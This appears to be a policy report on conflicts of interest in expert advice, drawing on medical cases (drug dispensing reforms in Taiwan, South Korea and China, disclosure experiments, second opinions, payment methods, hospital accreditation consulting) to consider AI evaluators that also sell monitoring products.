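A rough calculation shows that a busy clinic could easily cover the cost of a pharmacist. If half of the roughly $3.20 spent on drugs at each visit was profit, a clinic earned about $1.60 per visit from dispensing. A pharmacist's average salary was $625 a month in 1997, so about 390 visits a month would have covered it. By 2001, demand for pharmacists had helped push the salary up to $1,870, which would have taken about 1,170 visits. Space and equipment would raise these figures, but a clinic with 2,000 visits a month would still have made a profit on dispensing.

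Chen and colleagues also measured the policy's effect across Taiwan from 1997 to 2000. They compared clinics that had no pharmacy when the policy began with nearby clinics that already had one. Among the clinics that started without a pharmacy, those that never added one cut drug spending by 7.1%. Spending did not fall at clinics that added one, or among the young and elderly patients whom the policy exempted. Very few patients moved to a clinic with a pharmacy, so switching cannot explain the result.

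The policy had little overall effect because so many clinics were exempt. The published version of the study, *Physician ownership of complementary medical services* (Chen, Gertler and Yang, 2016), estimates that the policy reduced total drug spending by 2.1% and the total cost of primary care by 0.5%.

The 7.1% estimate is much smaller than those of Chou and colleagues and is probably a better guide to the lasting effect. Three months may be too short for doctors to adjust, and when Chou and colleagues extended their first comparison to nine months, the saving shrank from $0.38 a visit to $0.29. They suspected that some doctors had begun sending patients to particular pharmacies in return for payment. The two studies also disagree about how many clinics had a pharmacy before the policy. Chen and colleagues found that at least a third did.

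Chen and colleagues also looked for benefits from having the pharmacy in the clinic. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure might be more likely to collect their drugs if they did not have to go elsewhere, and a doctor and pharmacist who work together might make fewer mistakes. But the study found that patients were no better at keeping up their medication and that preventable complications were no less common. Doctors' strongest argument for selling what they prescribe therefore did not hold in this case, though separating advice from sales was always likely to do less harm with drugs than with surgery.

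### South Korea's ban and the common cold

South Korea went further in July 2000, when it banned doctors from dispensing drugs to outpatients, banned pharmacists from prescribing, and closed hospital dispensaries to outpatients. The rules applied almost everywhere at once, so researchers had no good comparison group.

Sylvia Park and colleagues partly got around this by comparing viral and bacterial illnesses. Antibiotics can cure bacterial infections but do nothing against viruses, so doctors who lose the profit should cut back mainly on antibiotics for viral illness. The study covered 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 clinics. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing* reports that the share of patients with viral illness who received an antibiotic fell from 80.8% to 72.8%, while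 the share for bacterial illness fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%.

Antibiotic prescribing therefore fell more among patients who did not need the drugs, which is what separating prescribing from selling should achieve. But doctors who could no longer sell antibiotics still prescribed them to nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illness. The ban removed only about a tenth of these prescriptions. Habit and patients' expectations probably account for many of the rest.

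This seems to conflict with the Chinese audits, which attributed most of the overuse to financial incentives. One possible reason is that Korean doctors had already lost part of their profit. From 1999 the national insurer reimbursed hospitals for what they had actually paid for a drug. This was meant to eliminate the margin, but suppliers continued to give secret discounts. A comparison of prescribing before and after July 2000 would miss any change this earlier policy had caused.

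Other data show a fall in prescribing. KIHASA, a South Korean health policy research institute, reports that the share of outpatients who were prescribed an injection fell from 61% to 46% in the year to May 2001. Yet Kim and Ruger (2008), in *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides*, note that the production and import of antibiotics rose steadily after the reform, so total use may have increased. Those supply figures are a crude measure of the ban's effect, because they include antibiotics for hospital inpatients, whom the ban did not cover.

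Prescribing for colds and similar infections improved much more in later years. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016) reports that the share of these cases treated with antibiotics in primary care fell from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013. Doctors were already barred from selling drugs in 2002, so the ban alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The government had also begun to review doctors' antibiotic use and publish the results. The ban may have made doctors more willing to respond to those measures, but nobody can tell from these figures.

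The ban did not save money either. Kim and Ruger report that the average number of drugs per case fell from 6.09 in 1999 to 5.80 in 2001, while the cost of drugs per episode rose by about 12%. Doctors had switched to more expensive products. High-priced drugs rose from 26% of clinics' outpatient prescriptions in March 2000 to 34% a year later.

Once doctors earned nothing from selling drugs, they had no financial reason to prefer cheap drugs with large margins. The law did not cut their ties to manufacturers, however, and foreign drug companies offered doctors sizeable non-cash benefits, which Kim and Ruger say affected what they prescribed.

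### China's zero mark-up

Chinese public hospitals could add up to 15% to the wholesale price of a drug. Hospitals relied on this income because the government had cut their subsidies and kept the fees for doctors' work very low. A reform that began in 2009 removed the profit by requiring hospitals to sell drugs at cost. The same hospital still prescribed and sold the drug, so the reform was not a structural separation.

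Fang and colleagues studied one county where 18 township health centres had to drop the mark-up in October 2010, while the county hospitals could keep it until October 2013. They compared the two groups using records of 82,356 inpatient admissions. Drug spending per admission fell by 47% in the health centres relative to the county hospitals, while spending on everything else rose by 32%. Total spending did not change significantly.

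The reform also allows an unusually clear test of whether doctors had been creating the demand. Without the mark-up, drugs should cost patients less. If patients had been deciding how many drugs to use, they would have used at least as many as before, so a fall in use suggests that doctors had been prescribing more than patients would have chosen. Removing a 15% mark-up lowers a price by at most 13%, so this price cut alone cannot explain the 47% fall in spending. However, provinces also began to buy drugs centrally, which may have lowered prices further.

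Spending rose most on services that doctors could easily order more of. Spending on tests, nursing and bed fees rose by 25% to 42%, while spending on medical materials hardly changed. Tests may already have been profitable, but Fang and colleagues suggest that doctors turned to them only after losing the easier income from drugs, because tests take more of their time than prescriptions do. The share of patients who had to return to hospital did not change much, so by that measure the switch from drugs to tests seems to have neither helped nor harmed patients.

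Other Chinese studies found much the same shift. *Differential effect of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy on provider-induced demand* examined 150 public hospitals in Shanghai, where spending on drugs fell, spending on services and tests rose, and patients' costs stayed the same. The study had no strong comparison group, so a better-designed study needs to confirm its conclusions.

Researchers disagree about whether providers also admitted more people. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy* found that inpatient care at township health centres doubled after the reform, apparently because the centres wanted the income. Fang and colleagues found that the centres treated fewer patients relative to the county hospitals. Their study has the better comparison group but covers only one county, while the other uses nationally representative data, so both results could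 be right.

### Ownership, lost income and other things to sell

The reforms differed in whether they removed the doctor's financial stake in drug sales. Taiwan let clinics keep selling drugs if they hired a pharmacist, much as the Stark law's in-office exception lets a practice own a scanner. Taiwanese doctors could also secretly own a pharmacy registered in a pharmacist's name. One researcher counted pharmacies as likely "gateway" pharmacies of this kind if they received at least 70% of their prescriptions from a single clinic group, and estimated that only 3.6% of clinics used one in 2000. Few clinics needed one because they could legally sell drugs by hiring a pharmacist. South Korea closed that legal route for most outpatient drugs, but it set no penalties for breaking its rule against a hospital and a pharmacy sharing a building.

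Rules for AI evaluators could easily leave a similar loophole. If a rule barred an evaluator from selling monitors but let it own a monitoring company with separate staff, the evaluator would still profit from finding that a client needs a monitor.

Governments also differed in how much of doctors' lost income they replaced. Taiwan raised the consultation fee by about $0.80 a visit. Chou and colleagues found no sign that clinics without a pharmacist ordered more tests or saw patients more often to make up the rest of the lost income, and Chen and colleagues found only a slight rise in tests. The higher fees offset the savings on drugs, so total spending per visit did not fall significantly. This may satisfy a government that wants less biased prescribing, but it won't satisfy one that mainly wants to save money.

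South Korea paid far more. After doctors threatened to close their clinics, the government agreed to raise outpatient consultation fees by 72% and prescribing fees fivefold. The average clinic's income rose from 299 million won in 1998 to 338 million in 2001. Fees for insured services rose by up to 33% in clinics but by 10% at most in hospitals, and fell slightly in the larger hospitals. According to Kim and Ruger, hospitals responded by selling more services that the national insurance did not cover and whose prices the government did not control. These services' share of general hospitals' profits rose from 19% to 26%.

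This suggests that sellers who lose income try to replace it elsewhere, but it does not prove that full compensation would have stopped them. A hospital that profits from uninsured services has a reason to sell more of them even when its other income is secure.

China is the clearest example of why it matters what else the adviser can sell. When its reform removed almost all the profit on drugs, hospitals turned to tests and other services. The same happened under a rule that capped drugs at 45% of revenue in top-tier hospitals. Doctors cut spending on drugs but raised it on other services, so total spending barely changed, according to a study cited by Fang and colleagues.

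*Impact of zero-markup consumable policy and national procurement of coronary stents* describes how the government later also abolished the 10% mark-up that hospitals had earned on consumables such as coronary stents. Each of these rules covered one type of product, but hospitals still advised patients on all of them. Similarly, an AI evaluator that could no longer sell filters might recommend retraining, advice or more tests, which it could still sell.

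## Do disclosure, second opinions and changes in pay reduce biased advice?

Some rules ban advisers from selling drugs or owning scanners, but most professions prefer milder remedies that leave advisers free to sell. They require advisers to disclose the conflict, encourage second opinions, or stop paying advisers for each extra service. Each of these can reduce biased advice in some conditions, but disclosure sometimes makes the advice worse, and changing how advisers are paid can replace overtreatment with undertreatment.

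### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosure should help by making clients more sceptical. A patient who knows that the doctor owns the scanner can give less weight to the advice to have a scan. But this works only if the patient can estimate how much the doctor's interest affected the advice, and if the doctor gives the same advice as before.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with 147 students and six jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses of its value. "Advisers" examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The others earned more when the guess was too high, and in half of these cases the estimator received a note in large type disclosing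 this. The results are in Cain's dissertation, which has the same title.

| Average per round | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

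Disclosure led advisers to inflate their advice by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but only by about $2.50. These estimators made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in pay was of borderline statistical significance.

The average guess after disclosure was close to the jars' average value of $18.16 only by accident. Nearly everyone underestimated the coins, and inflated advice partly offset that error, while individual guesses were further off. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people to estimate the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 when the estimator did not know about the conflict and $255,000 when the estimator did. Estimators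 again earned less after disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

Two likely reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure are that they expect the client to discount the advice and try to make up for it, and that they feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) looked for both and found stronger evidence for reduced guilt, because people judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came with it. The evidence that advisers try to make up for discounting was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they thought clients would ignore obviously inflated advice.

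Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse roll. When advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers took it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest that the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure when they learned of the conflict from someone else. They were also less likely to follow bad advice when they could decide in private or had time to think.

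Surgeons' patients show a similar pattern. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied consultations between surgeons and 219 men with prostate cancer, for whom surgery was one of three equally effective options. The surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery in 35 consultations. Afterwards, 71% of the men in those consultations leaned towards surgery, compared with 25% of the others (University of Utah, 2016). The two groups had similar preferences beforehand, but the surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more strongly, which could explain much of the gap.

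A randomised test gives a better estimate of the effect of disclosure alone. Sah and colleagues showed 447 men without prostate cancer a video of an actor playing a surgeon. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 74% of the men chose surgery over radiation, compared with 64% when he did not. The men who heard the admission were more likely to think the surgeon was biased, but they also trusted him more. The bias was a specialist's preference for his own treatment, so disclosing a payment might have a different effect.

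Laboratory results on disclosure are mixed, as Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust*. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most doctors with a conflict of interest are not lying, and their patients have no reason to think they are.

### Advisers who can avoid the conflict

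Disclosure works much better when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help other people estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. In the first experiment, every adviser gained from overestimates. Disclosure again made the advice more biased. On average, it was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

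In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could instead choose to earn a bonus if their client was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the pay that created a conflict. When they had to disclose their choice, only 33% chose it. The average advice went from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of clients who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it.

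A third experiment, with 248 advisers, compared compulsory and voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 23% when they could choose whether to disclose and 16% when they had to. Voluntary disclosure probably worked because the experimenters told clients when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, people may not notice that a disclosure is missing.

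These results are relevant to AI because an evaluator can avoid the conflict by not selling monitors, whereas a surgeon can't easily give up surgery. A duty to disclose might discourage some evaluators from starting a product business. It is less likely to persuade a company to close one that already pays its staff, since the advisers in the experiment gave up only a few dollars.

### Public registers of payments

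American drug companies paid doctors $3.6 billion in 2019, according to *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021). Several states required companies to disclose such payments before a national law began requiring it in 2013.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Massachusetts, which introduced its disclosure law in 2009. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors' prescribing there with prescribing in neighbouring states without such a law. Prescriptions fell for all three types of drug studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics (Medical Xpress, 2020). Brand-name prescriptions fell most, as the law intended, but generic prescriptions fell too. Manchanda told Medical Xpress in 2017 that some doctors may have become so cautious that they prescribed too little.

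Other studies are less encouraging. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues found in 2012 that earlier disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on the choice between brand-name and generic drugs. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, which examines a 2009 disclosure law, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In an earlier version of their study of payments, Guo and colleagues found that doctors who prescribed heavily still received high consulting and speaking fees after disclosure.

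If registers change prescribing, they probably do so by making doctors more careful, because patients rarely use them. A national survey published by Pham-Kanter and colleagues in 2017 found that only about 5% of adults knew whether their own doctor had received industry payments. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* found that trust in the medical profession fell slightly after the national register opened, by 0.35 points from an average of 15.3, relative to trust among people in states that already had disclosure laws.

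Mailing disclosures directly to patients does not seem to help much more. In a randomised experiment described in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021), the letters taught patients about the payments, but the paper concludes that disclosure cannot be a "panacea" if patients are supposed to allow for bias when they make decisions. Trust in doctors did not change overall, according to a summary in *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, but among patients who still remembered the letter three months later, about a fifth trusted their doctor more.

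### The list of other scanning centres

Since 2011 the in-office exception to the US Stark law has required a more practical kind of disclosure. A doctor who refers a Medicare patient for an MRI, CT or PET scan within the doctor's own practice must tell the patient in writing that they can have the scan elsewhere, and must list other suppliers nearby.

The list may help a patient who would prefer another centre, but it does not help them decide whether the scan is necessary. A patient who follows the notice may therefore have the same unneeded scan elsewhere. Patients may also feel awkward about going to another centre, like the people in the dice experiment. If many patients did leave, the doctor would earn less from recommending scans and might recommend fewer. GAO's figures on self-referral cannot show whether this happened, because they end in 2010.

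### Second opinions

A second opinion can reduce biased advice because the second expert may correct the first, and the first may be more careful if they expect to be checked.

The best test of second opinions in medicine is a trial covering 149,276 births in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, randomly assigned 34 hospitals either to require second opinions or to continue their usual practice. In the first group, a doctor who wanted to perform a non-emergency caesarean first had to consult another doctor, who followed written guidelines. Randomising whole hospitals kept doctors in the comparison group from picking up the policy from colleagues.

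The policy cut the caesarean rate by about 7% relative to the comparison hospitals, though the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 14%. Most of the reduction came from operations that doctors decided on during labour, where the policy could prevent 22 caesareans per 1,000 deliveries. Mothers and babies were no worse off, and mothers were just as satisfied. According to *Reducing Caesarean Sections*, the researchers had hoped for a 25% reduction. A commentary by Porter and Bhattacharya (2004), *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections*, called the benefit "marginal" in its title.

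The trial did not measure whether the avoided operations had a financial motive. The second doctor usually worked in the same hospital and probably shared many of its habits, which may be why the effect was small. S. London, who summarised the trial for the Guttmacher Institute, reports that 87% of those surveyed thought the policy feasible in public hospitals, but only 41% thought it feasible in private ones. The low figure for private hospitals is a serious limitation, since doctors there are probably more likely to earn extra from a caesarean.

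### When the second expert sells the same treatment

A second opinion is less useful if it comes from another seller. In an invented example, half of all clients need an expensive fix, and sellers recommend it to all of those clients and to 60% of the rest.

- A client who hears one seller recommend the fix has a 63% chance of needing it.
- If a second seller independently agrees, the chance rises only to 74%.
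- If the second adviser sells nothing and wrongly recommends the fix to just 5% of clients who don't need it, agreement raises the chance to 97%.

The second adviser's independence also affects how honest the first seller is. Another seller would contradict a false recommendation 40% of the time, while an adviser with nothing to sell would do so 95% of the time. The example assumes that the two sellers make separate errors, which favors the second seller. If both had the same training and the same reason to exaggerate, they would often be wrong about the same clients, and their agreement would be even weaker evidence.

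Second opinions from rival sellers can still help. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, tested this in a laboratory market where the same experts diagnosed the problem and sold the treatment. Letting customers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment and, according to the working paper, made the market more efficient. When second opinions became cheaper, customers asked for more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further.

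The benefit of second opinions disappeared in a real market when Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) took computers to repair shops and told some shops what another expert had said. This did not raise the share of successful repairs or lower the average price. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets*, show in theory that better diagnostic tools may not help either. Sellers who can identify minor problems more accurately may lie about them more often, while customers seek no more second opinions than before.

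Clients also struggle to use a second opinion even when it is unbiased. In experiments by Cain and colleagues, people gave biased advice the right weight only when they received both opinions at the same time, they knew which adviser had a conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An AI developer that receives two long technical reports several months apart will probably find them harder to compare.

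### Paying a salary or a fixed fee

Changing how advisers are paid directly targets the incentive behind biased advice. A doctor on a salary earns the same whether or not a patient comes back, and a doctor who receives a fixed sum per patient (capitation) loses money on each extra service.

In a 1987 study, Gerald Hickson and colleagues randomly assigned 18 trainee paediatricians at one clinic to receive either a salary or a fee for each visit. Over nine months, patients of the doctors paid per visit averaged 2.70 visits, compared with 2.21 for patients of the salaried doctors. Most of the extra visits were check-ups for healthy children, and the doctors paid per visit scheduled more of these than national guidelines recommended.

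But the salaried doctors missed more of the check-ups that the guidelines recommended. Their patients averaged 0.22 emergency visits each, compared with 0.12 for patients of the doctors paid by fee, and saw their own doctor on a smaller share of visits. The fees therefore produced both unnecessary and useful care. The study included only 18 doctors, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results, and trainees may respond to money differently from doctors who own a practice.

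*How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) reports an experiment in which 42 medical students chose how many services, from zero to ten, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. The experimenters decided what each patient needed, so they could measure overtreatment and undertreatment exactly. Some students earned a fee per service, which usually made ten services the most profitable choice. The others received a fixed sum per patient and had to cover the cost of treatment, so they earned most by providing no services. To give the students a reason to care about the patients, the experimenters turned each patient's benefit into a donation that paid for real eye operations.

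| Services the patient needed | Services given: fee per service | Services given: fixed sum | Benefit lost: fee per service | Benefit lost: fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Students paid fees gave too much care to patients who needed little, while students paid a fixed sum gave too little to patients who needed a lot. The difference in lost benefit between the two payment methods was statistically clear only for the healthiest patients. Averaged over all patients, the loss was 10% with fees and 13% with a fixed sum, so the change in pay mainly changed which patients bad advice harmed. Few students were purely selfish, as they picked the most profitable option only 8% of the time.

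California's insurer-owned hospitals, with their mostly salaried doctors, showed a similar trade-off outside the laboratory.

Payment experiments have become popular, but few involve doctors. *Looking inside the lab* (Finocchiaro Castro, Guccio and Romeo, 2024) reviewed 56 laboratory experiments on the supply of health care, and practising doctors took part in only 11. *How medical insurance payment systems affect the physicians' provision behavior in China* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 practising doctors. They gave too much care when they earned fees, but very nearly the right amount when they earned a fixed sum that depended on the type of case. A fixed sum that is higher for difficult cases gives doctors less reason to neglect the sickest patients, but it also gives whoever makes the diagnosis a reason to make the case look more difficult.

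*Custom-made health-care* found that neither fees nor a fixed sum led to the best care and recommended mixing the two. Another approach is to pay a bonus for good advice, as in *Physicians’ incentives, patients’ characteristics, and quality of care*, where participants earned one if they came within one service of what the patient needed. An experimenter can do this because they know the right answer, but someone paying for a credence good usually doesn't know it.

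The effect of pay is also less certain in large organisations. A study led by Douglas Conrad found no significant differences in the use or cost of care between doctors in American medical groups who were paid in different ways, according to the University of Washington. Perhaps colleagues' habits and the group's rules mattered more than how a doctor was paid, or perhaps doctors had chosen groups that suited them.

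A fixed fee for testing would reward an AI evaluator for running fewer tests. It would also do little to stop the evaluator from overstating risk if the evaluator could still sell a monitor afterwards.

| Remedy | What it changes | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the client knows, and sometimes whether the adviser accepts a conflict | Raised inflated advice from $20.16 to $24.16 when advisers could not avoid the conflict; cut the share accepting an avoidable one from 63% to 33% | Several randomised experiments, mostly with small stakes; mixed field evidence on registers |
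| Second opinion | The chance that someone corrects bad advice | About 7% fewer caesareans; no benefit in computer repair | One large randomised trial, not designed to test financial bias; little evidence on rival sellers |
| Salary or fixed fee | The profit from each extra service | 18% fewer visits with a salary; 33% fewer services with a fixed sum, with undertreatment of patients who needed most | Small randomised studies that mostly agree; mixed field evidence |

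## What happened when hospital inspectors also sold advice to hospitals?

American hospital accreditation is medicine's closest counterpart to an AI evaluator that also sells products. Private organisations inspect hospitals for Medicare, and some also sell those hospitals advice on how to pass. Members of Congress were questioning the arrangement by 2006, and the government decided to restrict it in June 2026.

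A hospital must meet federal health and safety standards before Medicare will pay it. It can ask state inspectors to check, or choose a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS treats the hospital as meeting the standards. CMS (2026) counts nine of these accreditors, which inspect more than 9,000 hospitals and other health providers a year. The hospital pays the accreditor for the inspection, whether or not it also buys advice.

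Four of the nine accrediting organizations also sell consulting, according to CMS's new rule, *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). These four review a hospital's policies, help it correct problems and run practice inspections that end in a written report. Some advertise that a practice inspection shows the hospital what to expect from the real one. The other five teach hospitals about the standards for free.

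The main fear is that an accreditor will be lenient with hospitals that buy its advice. In the earlier worked example, an evaluator that could sell a fix gained by overstating the risk. But an accreditor inspects the hospital again after selling it advice. If the hospital fails, the advice looks worthless, and the hospital may take both contracts elsewhere. CMS also thought that an accreditor might exaggerate the faults of hospitals that had not bought consulting, to make the service look more valuable. An AI evaluator would have a similar reason to be lenient if it tested a system protected by its own monitor.

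### The Joint Commission's firewall

The Joint Commission is the largest hospital accreditor, and its nonprofit affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, sells consulting to hospitals. Press reports in the mid-2000s put the affiliate's revenue at nearly $33 million, most of it earned directly or indirectly from helping hospitals win the Joint Commission's approval. About 99% of the hospitals that the Joint Commission reviewed were accredited. On its own, this rate is weak evidence of leniency, because hospitals prepare for inspections and can correct faults afterwards.

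Better evidence that inspectors were missing problems came from GAO, the congressional watchdog. In 2004 it found that the Joint Commission had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state inspectors found deficiencies (*JCAHO under fire again*, 2006). Two years later, Senators Charles Grassley and Max Baucus and Representative Pete Stark, who had sponsored the self-referral law, wrote to ask the Joint Commission whether it could judge hospitals independently while its affiliate profited from helping them pass (Senate Finance Committee, 2006).

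The Joint Commission tried to address this conflict with a firewall. Consultants and inspectors were separate staff, and neither group was supposed to tell the other what it learned about a particular hospital. In principle this works like blinding in a drug trial, because inspectors cannot favour consulting clients if they do not know which hospitals are clients. But it does not remove the organisation's financial interest, and senior managers may know about both businesses.

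At the request of the three politicians, GAO (2006) examined the relationship. It reviewed conflict-of-interest policies and financial documents, and interviewed staff and board members from both organisations, the affiliate's clients and CMS officials. It concluded that the organisations had made progress in preventing improper sharing of information about hospitals, but that the firewall needed continued monitoring, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *GAO wants continued monitoring of Joint Commission/JCR firewall*.

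Stark said the GAO report showed that the Joint Commission had "substantial control" over the affiliate, which created many opportunities for conflicts of interest, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *Stark*. Years later, a commenter on the new federal rule cited the same report as evidence that the firewall was sound.

Neither reading settles whether inspections were biased. GAO set out to describe how the two organisations were related and what they had done to prevent improper sharing of information. It did not compare the inspection results of consulting clients with those of other hospitals, a comparison that would show whether inspectors treated clients more leniently.

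### When government inspectors checked again

CMS used to measure accreditors' accuracy by sending state inspectors to a sample of facilities that an accreditor had recently inspected. They looked for "condition-level" deficiencies, which are serious enough to substantially limit a facility's ability to provide adequate care or to endanger patients. If the state inspectors found one and the accreditor had not reported a comparable problem, CMS counted the accreditor's whole inspection as a miss. The "disparity rate" is the number of misses divided by the number of repeat inspections.

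The table gives the average rates for all approved accreditors in the 2019 fiscal year, from the figures that CMS reports.

| Type of facility | Inspections that missed a serious deficiency | Change from 2018, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 46% | +5 |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 45% | +7 |
| Hospitals | 42% | −5 |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 34% | −7 |
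| Hospices | 19% | +3 |
| Home health agencies | 8% | −11 |

The high miss rates for hospitals do not show how many of the misses are due to leniency. The measure counts serious faults that the state found and the accreditor missed, but not the reverse, so the rate would be above zero even if both teams were equally careful. Suppose a hospital has two serious faults, and each team independently has a 70% chance of finding each one. The chance that the state finds a particular fault and the accreditor misses it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. With two faults, about 38% of inspections would count as misses even though neither team was lenient. Some faults may also have appeared between the two visits.

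The rates are even weaker evidence about consulting, because they combine the four accreditors that sell it with the five that do not, and they do not separate consulting clients from other facilities. All nine accreditors also have a reason to keep paying customers happy, whether or not they sell consulting. Home health agencies had by far the lowest rate, yet one commenter on the rule said that two of the accreditors that sell consulting have programmes for home health and hospice providers. Such a low rate would be surprising if consulting were the main cause of missed deficiencies.

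In 2018 Miranda Lam and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that 10.2% of Medicare patients with common medical conditions died within 30 days of admission to a privately accredited hospital, compared with 10.6% at hospitals inspected by the states. For surgical patients the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those at hospitals with other accreditors. Private accreditation seems to make little difference to deaths. But hospitals choose who inspects them, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and the study did not examine consulting.

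### The rule of June 2026

The rule began with a 2017 article in the *Wall Street Journal* about hospitals that kept their accreditation despite serious problems. CMS investigated, and in 2018 it asked for comments on accreditors' consulting. The 128 comments it received were split about evenly on whether the consulting was a conflict of interest. Most of the accreditors and the facilities that used their consulting said it was not. CMS proposed a rule in 2024, announced the final version on 12 June 2026 and published it four days later. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027.

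Accreditors face limits on when they may sell consulting, including practice inspections, to facilities whose accreditation counts for Medicare. Most facilities have an inspection every three years.

| Situation | May the accreditor sell consulting to the facility? |
|---|---|
| Before its first inspection by that accreditor is complete | No |
| In the 24 months after an inspection | Yes |
| In the 12 months before the next scheduled inspection | No |
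| In response to a complaint that the accreditor received | No |
| After state inspectors investigate a complaint and find serious deficiencies | Yes, but only about those deficiencies |
| When the accreditor does not accredit the facility | Yes |

An accreditor also cannot avoid the limits by moving the work to a consulting division or a separate company that it has set up.

Accreditors that sell consulting must also have a firewall between consultants and inspectors, who must be separate staff in separate divisions or companies. Inspectors may not market the consulting to the facilities they accredit. One commenter had told CMS that an accreditor's inspection staff had aggressively promoted its consulting. An accreditor that breaks the limits on consulting could face a formal review or lose its approval.

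Other restrictions cover personal interests. An accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees may not help inspect a facility, influence the result or see the records if they have had a financial, employment or similar tie to the facility in the past two years. Ties through close relatives also count, including in-laws and the spouses of grandparents. The ban does not name board members, although CMS notes that in most cases they have ties to facilities that their accreditor inspects, and many of them run one.

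The rule also changes how the government checks accreditors. Instead of inspecting a hospital after the accreditor's visit, state or federal inspectors will accompany the accreditor's team on a sample of visits, usually with one government inspector for each accreditor inspector. The government inspectors will report to CMS, which will settle any disagreement. An accreditor with poor scores must submit an improvement plan, which CMS may publish.

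### What the rule still allows

The rule mainly stops accreditors from coaching a hospital shortly before inspecting it, so an accreditor can still find a fault and then sell the hospital help in fixing it. CMS considers the two years after an inspection the best time for consulting, because the findings are fresh and the hospital has time to make lasting changes. That is a reasonable argument for combining the two roles, but combining them gives the accreditor a reason to find more faults. CMS observed that a hospital might assume hiring its accreditor's consultants is the most direct way to pass next time. Medicare's sleep-test rule is stricter because it blocks sales of this kind.

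A 12-month gap between advice and inspection makes it harder to tailor the advice to the inspection, but the accreditor still profits if the hospital passes, so it still has a reason to be lenient. If a hospital buys advice in the first two years of the inspection cycle, the same accreditor will carry out its next inspection and will still want the advice to look effective. By contrast, organisations that review Medicaid health plans for the states may not review a plan that they have privately accredited within the previous three years. Applying a three-year gap to hospital consulting would have amounted to a ban, because the inspection cycle lasts three years.

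The definition of consulting is another possible weakness. It covers reviewing a particular facility through something like a practice inspection and helping it correct faults before the real one, but not general teaching. CMS said in its replies to comments that selling marketing advice to an accredited facility would also create a conflict and fall under the rule, but the definition quoted in ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) does not mention marketing. ACHC, an accreditor, has asked for confirmation that the limits apply only to advice about a specific organisation's practices. It expects the rule as a whole to have very little effect on the organisations it accredits.

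### Objections and replies

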